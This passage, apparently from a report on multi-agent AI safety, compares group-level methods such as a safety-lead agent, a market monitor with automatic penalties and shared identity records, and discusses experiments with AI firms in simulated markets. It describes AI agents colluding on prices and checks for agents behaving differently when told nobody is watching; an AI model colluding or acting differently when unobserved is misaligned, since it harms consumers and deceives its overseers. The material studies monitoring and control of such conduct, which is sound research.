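| Method | What already existed | What is new for the group | Tests with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety lead and document | A model that acts responsibly when alone | Authority over everyone's work | Three kinds of task, five Claude models |
| Monitoring and penalties | Economists' measures of market concentration | Automatic penalties and a way back | One simulated market with two firms |
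| Trained persuader | Training a model on examples | Examples chosen to influence untrained teammates | Simulated games |
| Identity and reputation | Signed records and identity checks | Records that companies share | Payment systems in use, other uses mostly proposed |
| Separate markets | Isolated computing environments | Limits on trade with the outside economy | Proposed |

The safety lead depends most on earlier alignment work. It succeeds because the model already handles the conflict well when it does the whole job alone. With a model like GPT-4.1, which scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, a safety lead would probably achieve much less.

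The market monitor comes closest to being a method distinct from the tools built for single AI systems. It uses no information about any model's internals or reasoning, and it would work the same way if people ran the firms. Its parts come from economics and the regulation of human businesses, so it is new only in its application to AI safety.

Even against collusion, though, the Australian report recommends using such a monitor alongside tools for single agents. It suggests that companies read their agents' reasoning, inspect their internals for signs of coordination and test whether they behave differently when told that nobody is watching. A company that profits from high prices has little reason to do this, so the report also proposes an agreement that requires every participant to run these checks and share the results. Although the checks are familiar, this obligation exists only at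 the level of the group.

This supports a middle position, in which the tools share components but each group needs its own design. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in a companion paper also titled *Institutional AI*. They want to combine current alignment methods into an approach that aligns the whole system of interacting agents through the agents' roles, their incentives and what others can observe about them.

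Some of these methods need much more new design than others. Appointing a safety lead took a few extra instructions. For the market, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had to choose warning signs, thresholds and fines, and they tried several versions in pilot runs.

Nobody has yet compared these methods directly with the best single-system alternative. The market experiment could have included this comparison. Each agent wrote down its plans every round, so a monitor could have read each firm's plans separately and imposed the same fines. The experiment shows that penalties can work where a written ban fails, but without that test it doesn't show that the monitor had to watch the whole market.
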